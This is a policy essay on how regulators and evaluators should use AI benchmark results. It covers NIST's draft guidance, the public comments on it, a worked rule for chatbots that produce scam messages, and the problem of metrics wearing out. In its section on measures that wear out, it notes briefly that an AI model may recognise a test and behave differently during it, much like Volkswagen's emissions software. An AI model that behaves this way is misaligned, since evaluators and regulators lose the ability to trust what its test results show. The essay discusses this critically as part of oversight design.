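NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, but its guidance could influence what evaluators report and what buyers ask for. On January 30, 2026, it released AI 800-2, a draft about benchmarks that a program can run and grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the advice into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators should begin by documenting what they want to measure and how people will use the results. They should also say whether a benchmark measures that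 property directly or is only a proxy for it, and report the uncertainty.

A developer that followed this advice would have to state the purpose of every benchmark score in its system card. Only four of the 12 metrics audited earlier clearly had a stated decision, so this would be an improvement. But the developer could comply by giving a purpose such as "to compare this model with the last one", without saying what score would delay a release.

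NAAIMES, the international network, built on AI 800-2 in its July guidance. NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators toward properties that a machine can easily score. Yet its guidance covers only existing tests, and it recommends that most evaluators, once they have an objective, start by surveying public benchmarks. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it carefully may still not know what to do with the score.

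The second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), came out in August and starts from what an organization is trying to achieve. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation." An organization builds its own assessment from a set of "Events" and "Tools," which produce data on the concepts it cares about. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the framework's four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate.

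Suppose a school district wants an AI tutor that helps students without doing their homework. It might use a public benchmark later, but it would first write down that aim and the decision it faces, such as whether to buy the tutor for every school. It would then define what counts as doing the homework and design trials in which students and teachers use the tutor. After the trials, it would ask what the results mean for the purchase and what the trials missed.

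Marks, who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, worries that organizations will turn the framework into a checklist. An auditor can easily confirm that a district completed all four stages, but it is harder to judge whether the district asked a sensible question in the first.

The comment periods on the two drafts closed on March 31 and October 6, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of either. On November 24 it released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments until February 22. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without one.

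### What commenters asked NIST to change

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups argued that the draft, AI 800-2, includes too little about civil rights. The Alliance had used the draft's approach to test for racial steering in language models that recommended houses to buyers. The groups say the highest-stakes decisions in that work were about what to measure and why. People reading the raw data also found invented answers and broken prompts that automated scoring had missed. The groups asked NIST to recommend what an organization should do when an evaluation finds harm.

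Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that average accuracy hides whether a system is reliable. Across more than 500 runs of 14 models, the researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Suppose two AI agents each complete 90% of a company's tasks. One always fails at refunds and succeeds at everything else, so the company can send refunds to its staff. The other fails at a random 10%, so it has about a 35% chance of completing ten tasks in a row, and the company can't tell which tasks to check. The company might therefore give the first agent much more freedom.

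The Princeton researchers want reliability thresholds to inform deployment decisions, as they do in aviation. The comment draws on their own measurement framework, and they call their findings preliminary. But the example doesn't depend on their data, and it is a strong argument for reporting repeated runs.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by The Box Commons, a little-known group that promotes safety credentials for AI agents, points out that regulators and insurers may rely on results that evaluators produced for internal use. It asks for guidance on certification and on when to retest. An engineer can tolerate an ambiguous result, but an insurer setting a price needs to know whether a model that has changed since the test is still the one it agreed to cover.

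All three comments ask in some way for a clearer link between a result and what follows. NIST could reasonably reply that a general guide to benchmarks can't set a threshold for every hospital, bank and landlord. But it could ask evaluators to record their own organization's threshold, or to state that there isn't one.

### Two rules about scams

Suppose a consumer regulator is worried that chatbots write messages for criminals who pretend to be banks. The easiest rule would require each company to report its refusal rate for fraud requests every quarter. Company A reports 99% and Company B reports 96%. The regulator doesn't know whether they used similar prompts, how many fraud requests each receives or what it should do about either number. All it can do is fine a company that doesn't report.

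A better rule would begin with a choice that the regulator can make.

| | Reporting rule | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's choice | None stated | Whether a company must verify the identity of users who ask for messages in a bank's name |
| Evidence | A refusal rate on any prompts | An independent auditor grades 3,000 random requests of this kind and checks the monthly total |
| Limit | None | 10,000 usable scam messages a month |
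| Action | Fine for not reporting | Verify identities within 30 days if the lower bound is above the limit; do nothing if the upper bound is below it; otherwise, take one larger sample |
| End | None | Company can stop after two quarters below the limit |

Company A receives 2 million such requests a month, and the auditor finds that 30 of the 3,000 in the sample produced a usable scam message. That 1% failure rate amounts to about 20,000 messages a month, with one-sided 95% bounds of roughly 14,000 and 26,000. Company B receives 100,000 requests a month and fails on 120 of 3,000. That 4% failure rate amounts to about 4,000 messages a month, or 4,600 at the upper bound. Only Company A has to verify identities, even though it has the better refusal rate.

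The regulator acts only when the lower bound exceeds the limit, whereas the launch manager would launch only if her upper bound was below it. She was deciding whether to expose teenagers to something new, so she could reasonably make her own company prove its case. A regulator restricting a service that people already use may have to prove its case in court. For a weapons-related ability, a legislature might put the burden of proof on the company instead. Whoever writes the rule has to state who bears that burden, because it determines what happens when the evidence is unclear.

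The decision rule has weaknesses too. It favors small companies, and criminals may move to them. If a tenth of Company A's requests went to Company B, Company B would receive 300,000 a month and produce about 12,000 scam messages, enough to trigger the rule. The regulator would find out only at the next audit. Company A might also count fewer conversations as requests for bank messages, so the auditor would have to search the remaining conversations for requests the company had left out. Verification would also inconvenience honest users, including bank employees drafting real notices.

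The grading workload looks manageable. If each conversation takes three minutes to grade, 3,000 take 150 hours per company per quarter. The limit of 10,000 is harder to justify because it depends on how much harm a typical scam message does and how much privacy people should give up to prevent it. The regulator should publish its reasoning on both.

### Measures that wear out

Any such rule will become less accurate as companies and criminals adjust to it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that regulators should expect this and plan for it. Developers build models to do well on the tests that regulators use, so the tests are never fully independent of what they measure. When a test stops working, the usual response is to write a harder one, which soon fails in the same way. The paper calls on oversight bodies to ask why the test stopped working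 and whether their original assumptions were wrong.

Their example of a company adapting to a test is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software for its diesel cars that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The authors add that an AI model may learn to behave differently during a test without anyone telling it to.

They overstate one point when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is happening, with no human involved. A model may recognize a test and change its answers, but running a benchmark doesn't normally retrain it. The lasting changes usually come later, when developers train the next version on similar tasks or pick the version that scored best. Their argument works without the stronger claim, and the distinction is useful to a regulator because people make those later choices, which a rule can govern.

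They propose that an oversight body regularly check whether each measure still tracks the risk it was chosen for. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, top models that all score alike, and scores that improve while real-world outcomes don't. Several evaluators with different incentives would run the tests, and each measure would expire unless someone revalidated it. For the scam rule, the regulator could compare its monthly estimates with complaints to banks. If estimates fell by half while complaints kept rising, it would have to find out whether criminals had changed their wording, moved to another company's chatbot or stopped needing one.

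This requires data from after release, where Gasser and colleagues see the largest gap. In a March 2026 report they cite, NIST found that monitoring deployed systems is much less developed than testing them before release and lacks even settled terminology.

Regulators also need the legal power to make changes. The European Commission can amend the Act's computation threshold itself, through a delegated act. In California, a state department reviews the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. A computation threshold could be badly out of date by the time the legislature acts.

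Gasser and colleagues also prefer specifying a process to specifying a number, because people can adapt a process when a metric turns out to be inadequate. But a company can hold a review with engineers, researchers and affected users, then release the model whatever they say. A process needs a point at which someone can refuse the release, and the scam rule uses a number to set that point.

### Enforcement, fit and raw data

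Fixed metrics have advantages in law. If every company has to run the same prompts through the same grader, companies know what they must do, regulators can check compliance quickly, judges can tell whether a company complied, and buyers can compare the results. A metric that each company designs for its own product may fit the risk better, but it also lets the company choose an easy test. The EU code and California's law both give developers this freedom, despite that drawback, so that they can respond to new risks.

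The scam rule avoids part of the problem because the regulator sets the question, the limit and the sampling method, while the requests come from each company's own users. This approach works for a harm that is common and easy to recognize, but it would work badly for biological weapons, where there may be no real incidents to sample and the best test may change every few months. For biological weapons, the regulator probably has to let developers propose the test, then approve it and its threshold before the results are in.

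A legislature could also use both kinds of metric. It could require a refusal rate on a shared set of prompts as an inexpensive warning, and the regulator could spend most of its money on a few decision rules.

A decision rule can only cover a problem that somebody anticipated. The US database of vaccine reports helped reveal heart inflammation in young men because it collected individual reports of many kinds of harm. If the law had required only quarterly rates of the side effects known at launch, officials might have missed the inflammation. A chatbot regulator that receives only totals of scam messages would not learn about a new kind of fraud until victims complained.

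That is a strong argument for giving regulators access to raw data, including results for individual test items and the conversations behind an incident, but a weaker one for sending them everything. Real conversations contain private information, test records can help attackers, and an agency with ten analysts can't read a million transcripts. Requiring companies to keep the records for a few years and produce them on request would cost less and expose fewer records.

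Records kept for unknown future uses still need a limit, or companies will store sensitive conversations indefinitely in the name of safety. For the scam rule, the regulator could require Company A to keep the 3,000 graded requests for three years with names and account numbers removed. If a different scam appeared in the second year, investigators could search the old sample for early examples, which they couldn't do if the company had kept only the 99% refusal rate.
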